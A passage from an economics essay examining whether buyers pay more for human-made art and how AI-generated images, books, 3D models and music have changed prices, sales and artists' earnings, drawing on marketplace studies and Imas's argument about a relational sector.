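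Whether people can compare human and AI work side by side doesn't explain the results with real payment either. Abel and Johnson's readers saw one story each, and bidders in the planned British auctions will see either human work or AI work, not both. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers judged up to four games from a mixture of the two kinds, so they could compare, but they still paid no clear premium for human work. Side-by-side comparison matters in practice because shops and streaming services usually offer both, but on this evidence it isn't enough to make people pay more for human work.

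### One copy or many

All the experiments with real payments sold cheap things that nobody would expect to be unique. Newman and Bloom attribute the value of originals to the creative performance and the artist's touch, explanations that apply weakly to a print and hardly at all to a computer file. People who don't care who designed a mug might still care a great deal about who made a unique painting.

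The economist Alex Imas has evidence that people value uniqueness. In earlier experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people's willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. They seem to have liked having something that others wanted and could not have, a preference close to the one behind Anna's 600 euros for being the only owner.

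Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints, varying the number of copies and what bidders were told about AI's role. Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* that making a print the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work but only 21 per cent to that of AI-generated work. He concludes that AI makes a picture feel reproducible no matter how few copies exist.

These figures are increases, so they don't show whether the AI prints started from a lower value. Suppose a print in a large edition is worth 10 euros whether a person or AI made it. A sole copy would then be worth 14.40 euros if a person made it and 12.10 euros if AI did, a human premium of 2.30 euros, or 19 per cent. On those assumptions, an experiment that sold only prints from large editions would correctly find that buyers of those prints don't pay more for human work.

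Bidders may have bid less for the sole copy of the AI work because they expected lookalikes, not because they disliked machines. If so, the discount should shrink when the seller can convincingly limit supply, as Botto's organisers have tried to do, whereas a discount caused by dislike of machines would remain.

The price of a unique object also depends on the few buyers who value it most, rather than on the average buyer. Suppose 100 people would each pay 100 euros for a generated picture. If a person had painted it, 95 of them would still pay 100, but the other five would pay 200. The average premium for human work is then only 5 euros, which an experiment could easily miss. But if a single picture were auctioned, the painted one would sell for 200 euros, because two of the five would bid against each other, while the generated one would sell for 100.

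The result is different if the painter sells prints to all 100 people at one price. She would charge 100 euros, the same as for a generated print, because that would earn her 10,000 euros, while charging 200 would earn only 1,000 from the five who care. Those five would have paid another 500 euros in total, which they keep as consumer surplus. Some buyers can therefore be willing to pay more for human work without the artist earning more.

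It is uncertain whether such a minority exists. Abel and Johnson looked for one among readers who said they valued human writing, but those readers didn't pay more. The pop listeners are a more promising case. However, no experiment described here sold a unique painting to collectors for thousands of euros, so the evidence is weakest for the part of the market where the premium is likely to be largest.

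### Pictures without labels

Outside the laboratory, people often see pictures without labels and judge for themselves who made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. The blog's readers saw 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and judged whether a human had made each one, then named their favourite. The typical reader got 60 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

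Of the 9,152 people who also judged who had made their favourite picture, 76.6 per cent believed that a person had made it. Only 54.6 per cent of everyone else thought so about the same pictures. Chen and colleagues put the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for each person's general tendency to answer "human" and for how human each picture looked to others. The difference was nearly the same for generated favourites as for human ones.

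People may have liked these pictures more because they believed a person had made them, as happens with labelled pictures. Or they may have been moved by the pictures and inferred that a person must have made them. Dislike of AI art does not explain the whole effect, because even people with the best opinion of AI art showed a difference of 16.6 points, compared with 24.8 among those with the worst.

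People chose their favourite picture last, so some may have chosen from the pictures they had already called human. An experiment by Porter and Machery makes this less of a concern, because its 230 participants rated poems before judging who had written them. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit it to a human, whether or not a human had written it.

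Nobody paid for art in either study, and readers of one blog are not typical art buyers. Even so, the results suggest that some of the people most willing to pay extra for human work would pay it for AI-generated pictures they mistook for human work. Of those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37 per cent chose a generated picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

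## What happens to prices and earnings when machine-made work enters a market?

Researchers in the label experiments controlled how many pictures or stories people saw, but sellers in a real market choose how much to produce, and cheap software lets them produce far more. Even if buyers pay the same for machine-made and human-made pictures, a much larger supply can change what artists earn.

As with cloth and posters, cheaper production should increase supply and lower prices, which benefits buyers. Makers lose if buyers readily accept the cheap version as a substitute for their work. Those whose work is different enough may lose little, and those who adopt the new method may gain. Total spending could rise or fall. If the price of a portrait halves, portraitists as a group take in more money only if customers buy more than twice as many.

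Many online marketplaces fix their prices or charge a subscription, so prices there cannot fall when supply grows. Instead, each work is less likely to sell, or earns a smaller share of the same subscription revenue.

### The leaked image model

On 3 October 2022, the American company behind NovelAI, a paid writing tool, launched an image generator that specialised in anime. Three days later, hackers leaked the model online, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free. It spread quickly in China, where people had had little access to such tools. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, examined 197,068 orders on a leading Chinese platform where customers commission pictures from freelance artists.

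Demand for anime pictures could have changed in October even without the leak, for example when students began a new term, so comparing orders before and after the leak would not have been enough. Zhang and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a similar but unaffected market. For that market they chose wallpaper pictures, for which the leaked model was little use. Suppose the average price of an anime picture falls from 100 yuan to 60, while that of a wallpaper picture falls from 100 to 90. The anime price would probably have fallen by 10 yuan without the leak, so the estimated effect of the leak is a fall of 30 yuan.

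The method assumes that the two markets would have moved in parallel without the leak. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the markets moved together beforehand, as these two did. The comparison market must also be unaffected by the leak. If customers stopped buying wallpapers because anime portraits had become cheap, the estimate would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues report that the average price fell by 64 per cent, orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue rose by 56 per cent. These can't all be ordinary percentages, since selling 2.21 times as many pictures at 36 per cent of the old price would reduce revenue by about a fifth. They are consistent as changes in logarithms, because −0.64 and 1.21 add up to 0.57, close to the 0.56 reported for revenue. On that reading, the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by about three-quarters.

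The growth came mostly from cheap personal orders, while commercial orders changed little. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 per cent of the orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that customers, artists and the platform can all benefit.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because higher revenue doesn't imply higher hourly earnings. Suppose a picture used to sell for 50 euros and took five hours. If it now sells for 26.50, the artist has to finish it in about two hours and forty minutes to earn the same per hour. Someone using the software could easily do that, but someone drawing by hand probably couldn't. The 97 per cent includes both kinds of artist. The data also end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak, so newcomers had little time to build a clientele.

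### Labelled pictures in an image library

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and journalists license. In December 2022, the marketplace began accepting AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. It kept them out of some parts of the catalogue, such as pictures showing brand names, and Goldberg and Lam used those parts for comparison. Their sample contained more than 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers, according to *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025).

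The newest estimates are in Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Effect of admitting AI images | Whole market | Images and artists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

For every 100 images the market would otherwise have sold, it now sold 182, of which about 72 were made without AI and 110 with it. AI images made up roughly 60 per cent of sales and about 64 per cent of new images, so they sold nearly in proportion to their numbers. Buyers could see the labels and evidently did not mind them much, which fits the small or absent premium for human-made work in the experiments with real payment.

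The marketplace sets one price for all images, so this study cannot show how AI affects prices. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, so the 82 per cent rise in sales does not mean that they spent 82 per cent more. The download limit could also exaggerate the estimated growth, because customers who use more of their allowance on AI images have less left for images in the comparison categories, which exclude AI.

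Artists receive 33 per cent of the net price of each licensed image, so a 28 per cent fall in sales probably reduced income from human-made images by a similar proportion. Goldberg also estimates that average quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent among images made without AI, and infers that weaker artists left. The 2025 version defined "quality" as how well an image's characteristics predicted that it would sell, which is reasonable for stock pictures but is a weak guide to artistic merit.

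The AI images were heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, and artists working without AI moved into niches. This may limit buyers' gains from the extra choice. The estimated rise in total sales has roughly doubled since the 2025 version, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

### Fewer bookmarks on Pixiv

NovelAI's launch also affected Pixiv, a Japanese website where people post anime and manga art. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, compared illustrators with comic artists. The generator could produce a single attractive picture but could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. In November 2022, about 22 per cent of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4 per cent of comics.

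Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the established artists adopted AI as their main method. Most of the AI pictures came from newcomers, and the illustrators among them posted about 15 works a month, compared with an average of 1.6 for established illustrators. Kim and colleagues estimate that established illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists. The decline was 14.3 per cent among illustrators who regularly linked to sites where they sold work or subscriptions. It was about 15 per cent among the most productive 1 per cent, while the least productive half posted 7 per cent more. Some of these occasional artists may have used AI for first sketches, though the data can't show this.

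Pictures on Pixiv are free to view, so illustrators there compete for attention. Many use free pictures to attract people who may later pay for a subscription or a commission. After the launch, an illustration received roughly 30 per cent fewer new bookmarks a month than it would have if illustrations had followed the same trend as comics. If paying customers declined in the same proportion, the artists would have lost a serious amount of income, but Kim and colleagues don't observe their earnings.

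Some readers may have turned from illustrations to comics, which would make the gap look larger than the illustrators' actual loss. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared franchises such as Pokémon and Naruto, whose fans post many pictures. Bookmarks fell most for the franchises with the largest influx of AI pictures. Uploads showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could more easily be due to chance.

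Illustrators adapted somewhat. Those whose usual subjects had attracted the most AI pictures began to draw characters from more franchises. Those who relied on descriptive tags popular with AI users, such as hair colour or clothing, used them less. Both responses resemble the move into niches on the stock-image marketplace. The data end in March 2023, and image generators have improved a great deal since, so comic artists may no longer be as safe as they were then.

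### Artists' wages

Wage and employment statistics show less disruption than the marketplaces do. Some artistic occupations are more exposed to language models, meaning that the models can do or assist with more of the work. Since late 2022, pay in these occupations has not clearly fallen relative to other artistic occupations. Most of the estimated differences are close to zero, and some are slightly positive. Employment may have grown more slowly in the exposed occupations, but that result depends on the method. Hours changed more clearly than pay, possibly because artists were trying out new tools and producing more versions of each piece.

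Artists who use AI mostly use it for ideas, drafts and learning, which helps to explain why their pay hasn't collapsed. But these comparisons could miss much of the damage. They rank occupations by what language models can do, so they may understate how exposed illustrators are to image generators. Average pay also covers only people who still have work, so an illustrator who used to earn 200 euros a month from commissions and now earns nothing may not appear in the wage figures.

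### Many 3D models, few sales

CGTrader is an online marketplace for digital 3D models, which people use in games, films, architectural plans and 3D printing. Its *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) covers sales from June 2025 to May 2026. AI-generated models made up 17.6 per cent of uploads, but only 2.6 per cent of purchases and 1.1 per cent of revenue. These shares imply that AI-generated models sold, on average, for about 42 per cent of the average price of other models.

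The contrast between uploads and sales is weaker evidence of poor demand for AI models than it seems. Buyers choose from a catalogue of more than two million models, most of them uploaded before CGTrader began accepting AI work around 2025. Listings grew by 18.5 per cent over the year. If that refers to the whole catalogue, AI models uploaded that year made up only about 2.7 per cent of it by the end, almost the same as AI's share of purchases. New models may sell better than old ones, in which case the AI models still did poorly for their age. But AI's share of purchases rose from about 1 per cent to 3.5 per cent during the year.

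Poor quality is the simplest explanation for the weak sales. In CGTrader's customer survey, 20 per cent of buyers had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7 per cent used them only after heavy editing, and 5 per cent said they worked well. Unlike a stock picture, which only has to look right, a 3D model has to function. A gap in its surface, for example, may cause a 3D print to fail. In Rogelberg's *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (2026), CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, also attributes buyers' preference for human-made models to quality. Her company has an interest in both kinds of work, since it earns most of its revenue from human-made models but is also developing AI tools for designers with the Chinese company Tencent, according to 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market*.

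Novelty may explain part of the difference from stock images. Goldberg and Lam point out that companies prefer pictures nobody has used before, partly because these help their pages appear in search results. A new picture is therefore worth something to them even if it is no better than the old ones. By contrast, somebody furnishing a virtual office needs a good model of a chair and hardly cares whether other people have used it.

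Some buyers may also dislike AI work as a matter of taste. Sales figures cannot separate this dislike from concerns about quality, because a buyer who rejects a badly made AI-generated model might have rejected the same model from a person. A general dislike of machine-made work is unlikely to be the main reason AI-made models sold badly at CGTrader, since buyers of stock images accepted labelled AI work in large numbers. It would become a more plausible explanation if AI-made models reached the same technical standard as human-made ones and still sold badly.

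Rogelberg reports that the marketing professor Dennis Zhang found something similar with smartphone apps. By April 2026, coding software had raised the number of new apps by about 160 per cent, but the number with more than ten reviews had fallen. Zhang suggests that less experienced people were making apps, and that users may also value scarcity and a human contribution. These results don't establish a cause, and new apps have had less time to collect reviews.

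CGTrader's sellers did badly even though AI models took little of the revenue. Purchases rose by 5.1 per cent and the average price fell by 9.7 per cent, so total revenue must have fallen by about 5 per cent, while more models competed for it. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) describes significant drops at CGTrader and its competitor TurboSquid. Sales of AI models were too small to account for this directly. Some customers may have started to generate simple models themselves, which would reduce sales without increasing AI's share of them. According to CGTrader, prices fell most for the lowest-rated models. This could be because customers were generating their own substitutes or because human sellers were undercutting one another.

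### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through software that detects AI-generated text. The share detected as AI-generated was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60 per cent during 2025.

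Books with AI text attracted about 61 per cent fewer reader ratings than other books from the same category and month. Only a little over a third of this gap remained when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, because less successful and less experienced authors were more likely to use AI. The large increase in new titles did not improve the 200 most-used books in each category and month, but it raised the number of moderately used ones.

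To estimate what readers gained, they used a model in which each book has an appeal δ, inferred from how many people use it. In its simplest form, consumer surplus is proportional to

ln(1 + Σ e^δ)

where the sum runs over all the books on offer. Suppose there is one popular book with e^δ equal to 10. Surplus is then proportional to ln 11, or about 2.40. Ten obscure books with e^δ of 0.1 each raise this to ln 12, or about 2.48. Readers now have eleven times as many books but only 3.6 per cent more surplus.

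Using a more elaborate version of the model, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus by less than 1 per cent in 2023 and about 7 per cent in 2025. In a newer revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they say only that the gain was modest. They also find that authors who were active before language models have since released more books, and that these authors' output without AI has been stable.

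Income can fall even when output is stable. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, obtained daily sales figures for 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon and checked their full texts for AI writing. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of the titles and earned 11.3 per cent of the revenue. Their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. None of the novels disclosed whether they contained AI text, so readers could not easily have avoided it.

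Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. Part of that difference arises because their sample starts with books published in January 2023, so older titles accumulate in it as their sales fade. Comparing each book's revenue up to 90 days after release is fairer. For novels without any AI text, this revenue fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. The exception was the genre group of fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per book rose by 35 per cent.

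That pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI books were taking money from human authors. A rise in fantasy's popularity would produce the same exception, and the people publishing without AI in 2025 may not have been the same people as in 2023. The two sets of results are compatible, since an author can publish as many novels as before and earn less from each.

### A fixed pool of royalties

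The novels without AI text lost the most ground in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, which lets readers borrow books from Amazon for a flat subscription fee. Music streaming works in a similar way. The law firm Venable (2026) explains that streaming services pool royalties and divide them by usage, so an artist's income also depends on how much people listen to other artists.

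Suppose a streaming service shares 1 million euros a month among 100 million streams, all of music by human artists, so each stream earns 1 cent. If 10 million of those streams move to machine-made tracks, human artists get 900,000 euros, a loss of 10 per cent. They also lose money if people play their music as much as before but add 10 million streams of machine-made tracks, because the same 1 million euros must then cover 110 million streams and each earns 0.91 cents.

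| Situation | Streams of human artists | Paid streams of machine-made tracks | Human artists receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million | 0 | €1,000,000 |
| 10 million streams move | 90 million | 10 million | €900,000 |
| 10 million streams added | 100 million | 10 million | €909,091 |
| 10 million fake streams added but not paid | 100 million | 0 | €1,000,000 |

The extra streams can also come from bots. A fraudster can upload thousands of generated tracks and have bots play each one a modest number of times, which attracts less suspicion than playing one track millions of times. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that every fraudulent payment from a finite pool leaves less for artists, labels and publishers.

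In October 2026, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across the whole catalogue. Deezer pays no royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

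If 85 per cent is still typical, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 per cent of all streams. In the million-euro example, these tracks would earn roughly 1,500 to 5,000 euros if fraudulent streams were filtered out, and 10,000 to 30,000 if they were not. Tracks that nobody plays earn nothing from the pool, however many there are, though they may make other music harder to find.

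Deezer's figures probably understate how much AI music people would listen to elsewhere, because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it benefits if other companies worry about fraud. AI tracks' share of streams has risen. It was about 0.5 per cent in 2025, when they made up 28 per cent of uploads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*.

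Many people listen to AI music without realising it. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet 57 per cent of the roughly 53,000 people who switched to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one such track. The two groups are different, and one track in a large collection is very little. Still, listeners who would pay less for a song if they knew it was AI-generated cannot do so if nobody tells them.

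### Buyers' gains and makers' losses

As with downloaded albums, part of what buyers gain from a lower price is money that makers lose. Suppose 100 people used to pay 50 euros each for an anime portrait and 335 people now pay 26.50, which roughly matches the changes on the Chinese platform. The first 100 save 2,350 euros between them, which artists used to receive. Any surplus the other 235 get is new, because they would not have paid 50 euros.

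In the streaming example, the subscription costs as much as before, so listeners gain only if they prefer the machine-made tracks to whatever they would have played instead. When bots play the tracks, nobody enjoys the music, and the fraudster takes money that would have gone to artists. The stock-image marketplace is a more favourable case for customers. They could have kept using human-made pictures at the same price, so many of those who switched presumably found something that suited them better.

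A flood of new work can also make buyers worse off if they take longer to find what they want. Zhang and Zhang (2026) study this effect with a theoretical model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. Total welfare keeps rising as AI works are added if each one makes searching only slightly harder, but it falls if searching becomes hard enough, even though prices are falling too. The result depends on an assumed value for how strongly clutter bothers buyers. Lasaite told 404 Media that CGTrader addresses the problem by ranking 3D models on sales and buyers' ratings instead of volume. That helps buyers, but new artists with no ratings could find it harder to get noticed.

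Zhang and Zhang predict that makers in the middle of the market will suffer most. Suppose buyers pay 20 euros for each point of quality, and software produces pictures worth 6 points at almost no cost. An illustrator who works at 7 points can charge only 20 euros more than the software, for a picture that could once have sold for 140. If the time she spends on it is worth 60 euros, she has to adopt the software or give up. A colleague who works at 10 points can still charge 80 euros, so he can carry on even if his time is worth 70.

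The evidence for a vanishing middle is mixed. Weaker artists seem to have left the stock-image marketplace, and prices on CGTrader fell most at the bottom. On Pixiv, however, the busiest illustrators cut back most, while the least busy posted more. Illustrators who post often aren't necessarily the most skilled, so the Pixiv result doesn't directly contradict the model, but it does show that being well established gave illustrators little protection when newcomers could produce ten times as many pictures.

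Sales on all these marketplaces exclude the pictures that people generate for themselves. If the company that generated its own lighthouse picture would otherwise have paid an illustrator 80 euros, she loses a commission, but no marketplace records a sale. Her loss is close to 80 euros if she can't spend the time on other paid work, and smaller if she can.

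## Will spending move towards work known to be made by people?

When a company generates a picture of a lighthouse for a cent instead of paying an illustrator 80 euros, somebody has almost 80 euros left to spend on something else. The economist Alex Imas argues that as AI makes more things cheap, people will spend a growing share of their money on goods and services they value partly because a person made or provided them. If he is right, artists could lose most of their routine commissions and still find more customers elsewhere.

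### From farms to the relational sector

Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent today. Machines made food cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent a smaller share of their income on it. Workers moved to factories and later to services.

Imas expects something similar to happen to commodities, meaning goods whose buyers don't care who made them. AI lowers their prices, so the same income buys more. When people can afford more, they don't buy proportionally more of everything. He thinks they will shift their spending towards what he calls the relational sector, which he defined on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services where human involvement is part of the value. It includes teaching, nursing and restaurants as well as paintings and concerts.

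Imas's evidence includes American household spending in 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education. But a restaurant meal or a degree still almost always involves people, so these figures can't show that the rich are paying for human involvement in particular. He also points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided it had gone too far and began hiring more baristas. It brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these customers had missed.

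Imas says workers' share of total income may well shrink. He thinks the argument works best for rich countries. Even there, it depends on who receives the gains. A household whose pay falls by 40 per cent while prices fall by 20 per cent can buy a quarter less than before, so it is unlikely to start paying for human-made art.

### Income effects and price effects

Cheaper commodities can change spending by making people richer (the income effect) and by changing relative prices (the price effect). Imas relies on a 2021 paper by the economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects account for over 75 per cent of past shifts between agriculture, manufacturing and services.

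A simplified version of their model, applied to human-made and machine-made goods, is

log(*s*ₕ/*s*ₘ) = (1 − σ) log(*p*ₕ/*p*ₘ) + η log *C* + constant

where *s*ₕ and *s*ₘ are the shares of spending that go to human-made and machine-made goods, *p*ₕ and *p*ₘ are their prices, and *C* is real income. The number σ measures how readily buyers switch to whichever kind becomes cheaper, and η measures how much faster demand for human-made goods grows as people get richer.

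Suppose human-made goods start with 10 per cent of spending, the relative price of machine-made goods halves, real incomes double, and η is 0.75.

| Human-made share of spending, starting at 10% | Price effect alone | Income effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers don't switch readily (σ = 0.75) | 11.7% | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Buyers switch readily (σ = 2) | 5.3% | 15.7% | 8.5% |

In the first row, both effects shift spending towards human-made goods, and the income effect accounts for three-quarters of the shift, about the same share as in the historical estimate. In the second row, the price effect more than cancels the income effect.

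The 75 per cent estimate concerns very broad sectors. People can't easily replace a haircut with a cheaper car, so σ between services and manufacturing is low. A generated picture is a much closer substitute for a drawn one, and customers of the stock-image marketplace switched in large numbers. The second row is therefore probably more accurate for newsletter illustrations. The first row may fit portraits and live concerts, where buyers want a particular person's work.

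### Wanting what others lack

The income effect would fade if people soon had all the human-made things they wanted. Imas thinks they won't, because they partly want to have things that others want and cannot get. He draws on the French thinker René Girard, who held that people largely learn what to desire from one another. Unlike hunger, the desire for a rarer picture than the neighbours' can last as long as the neighbours keep buying pictures.

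This kind of desire may be impossible to satisfy, but it doesn't have to attach to human work. *From Poussin to Pokémon* (Reyburn, 2026) reports that a venture capitalist paid $16.5 million for a rare Pokémon card in 2026. A person drew the picture on the card, but a machine printed it, and the buyer was surely paying for its rarity and fame. Houses with a sea view are exclusive too. In Imas's experiment, however, exclusivity added more than twice as much value to human-made prints as to AI-generated ones. That is a good reason to think AI art will do badly as a status symbol, but we can't infer from it how human-made art will compete with rare cards and sea views.

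A reply posted under Imas's essay, evidently by the economist Philip Trammell, makes a broader objection. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet they spend almost none of their income on human performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them other things to buy. AI should speed up the invention of new products as well as make existing ones cheaper. So billionaires' purchases today are a poor guide to what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich.

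Imas argued in the essay that the decline of craftsmen was only one stage. Most nineteenth-century households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt, and their richer descendants may choose differently. But many of those descendants can already afford a tailor and don't use one.

Trammell's objection is stronger when applied to the share of spending that goes to human performers than to the amount. If incomes quadruple while that share halves, the amount spent on them still doubles.

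### The string quartet

In *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966), the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why live performance keeps getting more expensive. Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet now as they did in Beethoven's day, while workers in most other industries produce far more per hour.

Suppose four musicians perform a half-hour quartet, which takes two hours of labour, ignoring rehearsals. If a factory worker makes one chair an hour and musicians earn the same wage, the performance costs as much in wages as two chairs. Better machines then allow the factory worker to make ten chairs an hour, and wages rise to match. Musicians must earn roughly as much or they will leave for the factory, so a performance now costs as much as twenty chairs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Concerts remain affordable, because two hours of a listener's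 wages still cover a performance. But the organisers' costs keep rising faster than prices in general, and audiences may decide to spend their money on other things.

The cost disease explains why human performance becomes relatively expensive, while Imas's argument is about why people would want more of it. Baumol and Bowen's musicians keep their jobs because nobody has found a way to perform a quartet live with fewer than four players. In Imas's account, the audience pays for human musicians even though a machine might do the job just as well. He expects the cost disease to reinforce the shift in spending, since people pay more for the same output in a sector that stays hard to automate.

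That reinforcement depends on musicians having well-paid alternatives. If AI also takes over factory and office work, musicians would have no better-paid jobs to move to, so organisers could hire them for less and concerts would become cheaper.

### What photography did to painters

The daguerreotype, the first practical kind of photograph, reached the public in 1839. Miniature painters, who made small portraits for people to carry or wear, suffered most. The Royal Academy in London showed several hundred miniatures a year around 1830 but only a few dozen by 1870. Many miniaturists later became professional photographers or found work colouring photographs by hand. The critic Walter Benjamin wrote in 1931 that most had become photographers by 1840, but that is surely too early, since there were hardly any portrait studios yet.

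In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas accepts that many portrait painters lost their livelihoods when clients switched to cheaper photographs. But painting as a whole flourished. Imas argues that the camera freed painters from copying appearances and so led them to Impressionism and eventually to abstract art. He adds that more people than ever now make a living as artists, counting those in film and music.

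Photography was probably one cause of these changes, but the timing fits less well than Imas suggests. He lists the Pre-Raphaelites among the painters who had perfected realism before the camera, but they formed their group in 1848, nine years after photography was introduced. Some painters evidently kept adding detail after a camera could record it. The Impressionists also benefited from ready-made paint in tubes and from dealers like Durand-Ruel. The growth in the number of artists may also reflect a world population that is several times larger and much richer than in 1839.

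The survival of painting also did little for the people whose work photography replaced. A miniaturist who was 50 in 1845 gained nothing from the prices that Monet's pictures fetched decades later.

Displaced painters could become photographers because cameras needed skilled operators, but customers can use an image generator themselves by typing a sentence. Painters also had decades to concentrate on what cameras did badly, such as colour or imaginary scenes, while a generator can imitate a new style soon after the first examples appear. A reader commenting on Imas's essay points out that photography automated representation, whereas AI also automates drafting, style and technical skill. The reader expects more people to make art and fewer to gain lasting recognition for it. The comparison with photography works best for buyers who want a picture by a particular person, which neither a camera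 nor a generator can supply.

### A few stars

Even if people spend more on human-made work, most of the money may go to a few artists. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen showed how small differences in talent can produce huge differences in income when one performer can serve a whole market.

Suppose 1,000 people each spend 10 euros a month on music, and two singers each perform in a hall with 500 seats. Everyone slightly prefers the first singer, but only half of them can get in, so the rest go to the second and each singer takes 5,000 euros. Then both start selling recordings for 10 euros. All 1,000 people buy the first singer's recording, so she takes 10,000 euros and the second singer gets nothing unless he cuts his price.

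This effect is weaker for handmade paintings, because a painter who finishes 20 canvases a year can't supply everybody. Her prices rise, and disappointed collectors buy from someone else. But if people want what others want, as Imas argues, they will compete for the same few names, and the most famous painter's prices may rise without much benefit to the tenth most famous.

Gallery sales are already very uneven. McAndrew (2026), in *The Art Basel and UBS Art Market Report 2026*, found that dealers represented an average of 32 artists in 2025 but made a third of their sales from their top artist and 58 per cent from their top three. The top artist's share was higher in 2019, at 43 per cent. Dealers also use profits from successful artists to support those who don't yet sell.

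Artists of middling skill have more to fear from cheap substitutes. Almost half of British illustrators have lost work to generative AI, according to an Association of Illustrators survey reported in Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026). Losing work could mean anything from one cancelled job to the end of a career, and illustrators who lost work may have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, competent illustrators could make a living from commissions without being famous, and Imas's argument is little help to those whose clients never cared who drew the picture.

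A higher price for each work doesn't guarantee a higher total income. Suppose 100 painters each sell 20 pictures a year at 500 euros, for a total of 1 million euros. If cheap machine-made pictures take over most of the market, the remaining buyers might pay 750 euros for a human-made one but buy only 800 a year. The painters' total income would then fall to 600,000 euros.

Imas also expects people who lose other jobs to move into art and similar work. If total spending on human-made pictures doubled to 2 million euros but the number of painters rose from 100 to 400, the average painter's income would fall from 10,000 euros to 5,000. Human work as such is not very scarce when much of the population is looking for work.

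### Art sales in 2025 and 2026

The art market offers a rough test of whether people spend more on art as they get richer. McAndrew reports that global sales rose by 4 per cent in 2025 to $59.6 billion but were still 7 per cent lower than in 2015, even before allowing for inflation. Over roughly the same period, the combined wealth of the billionaires on *Forbes* magazine's list almost tripled, from about $7 trillion to $20.1 trillion. The very rich evidently haven't spent a growing share of their wealth on art.

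This counts against the simplest version of Imas's argument, but not decisively. Much of the new wealth is in shares that their owners haven't sold, and art is a small part of the relational sector. People made nearly all the art sold in both years, so the totals can't show whether buyers are turning away from machine-made work.

Auction sales of recent art were particularly weak. Sales of postwar and contemporary art, meaning work by artists born after 1910, fell to $4.5 billion in 2025, the lowest in ten years and little more than half the 2021 peak. Sales of work by living artists fell by 10 per cent. Most auction sales are resales, so living artists receive little or nothing from them directly. Dealers' sales, which include new work, grew by 2 per cent to $34.8 billion.

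McAndrew reports that wealthy collectors made 20 per cent of their purchases by value directly from artists in 2025, twice the share in 2021. Among people who had been collecting for two years or less, 42 per cent preferred to buy this way. They may like to know the person who made their picture, as Imas would expect, but buying direct can also save them the dealer's commission.

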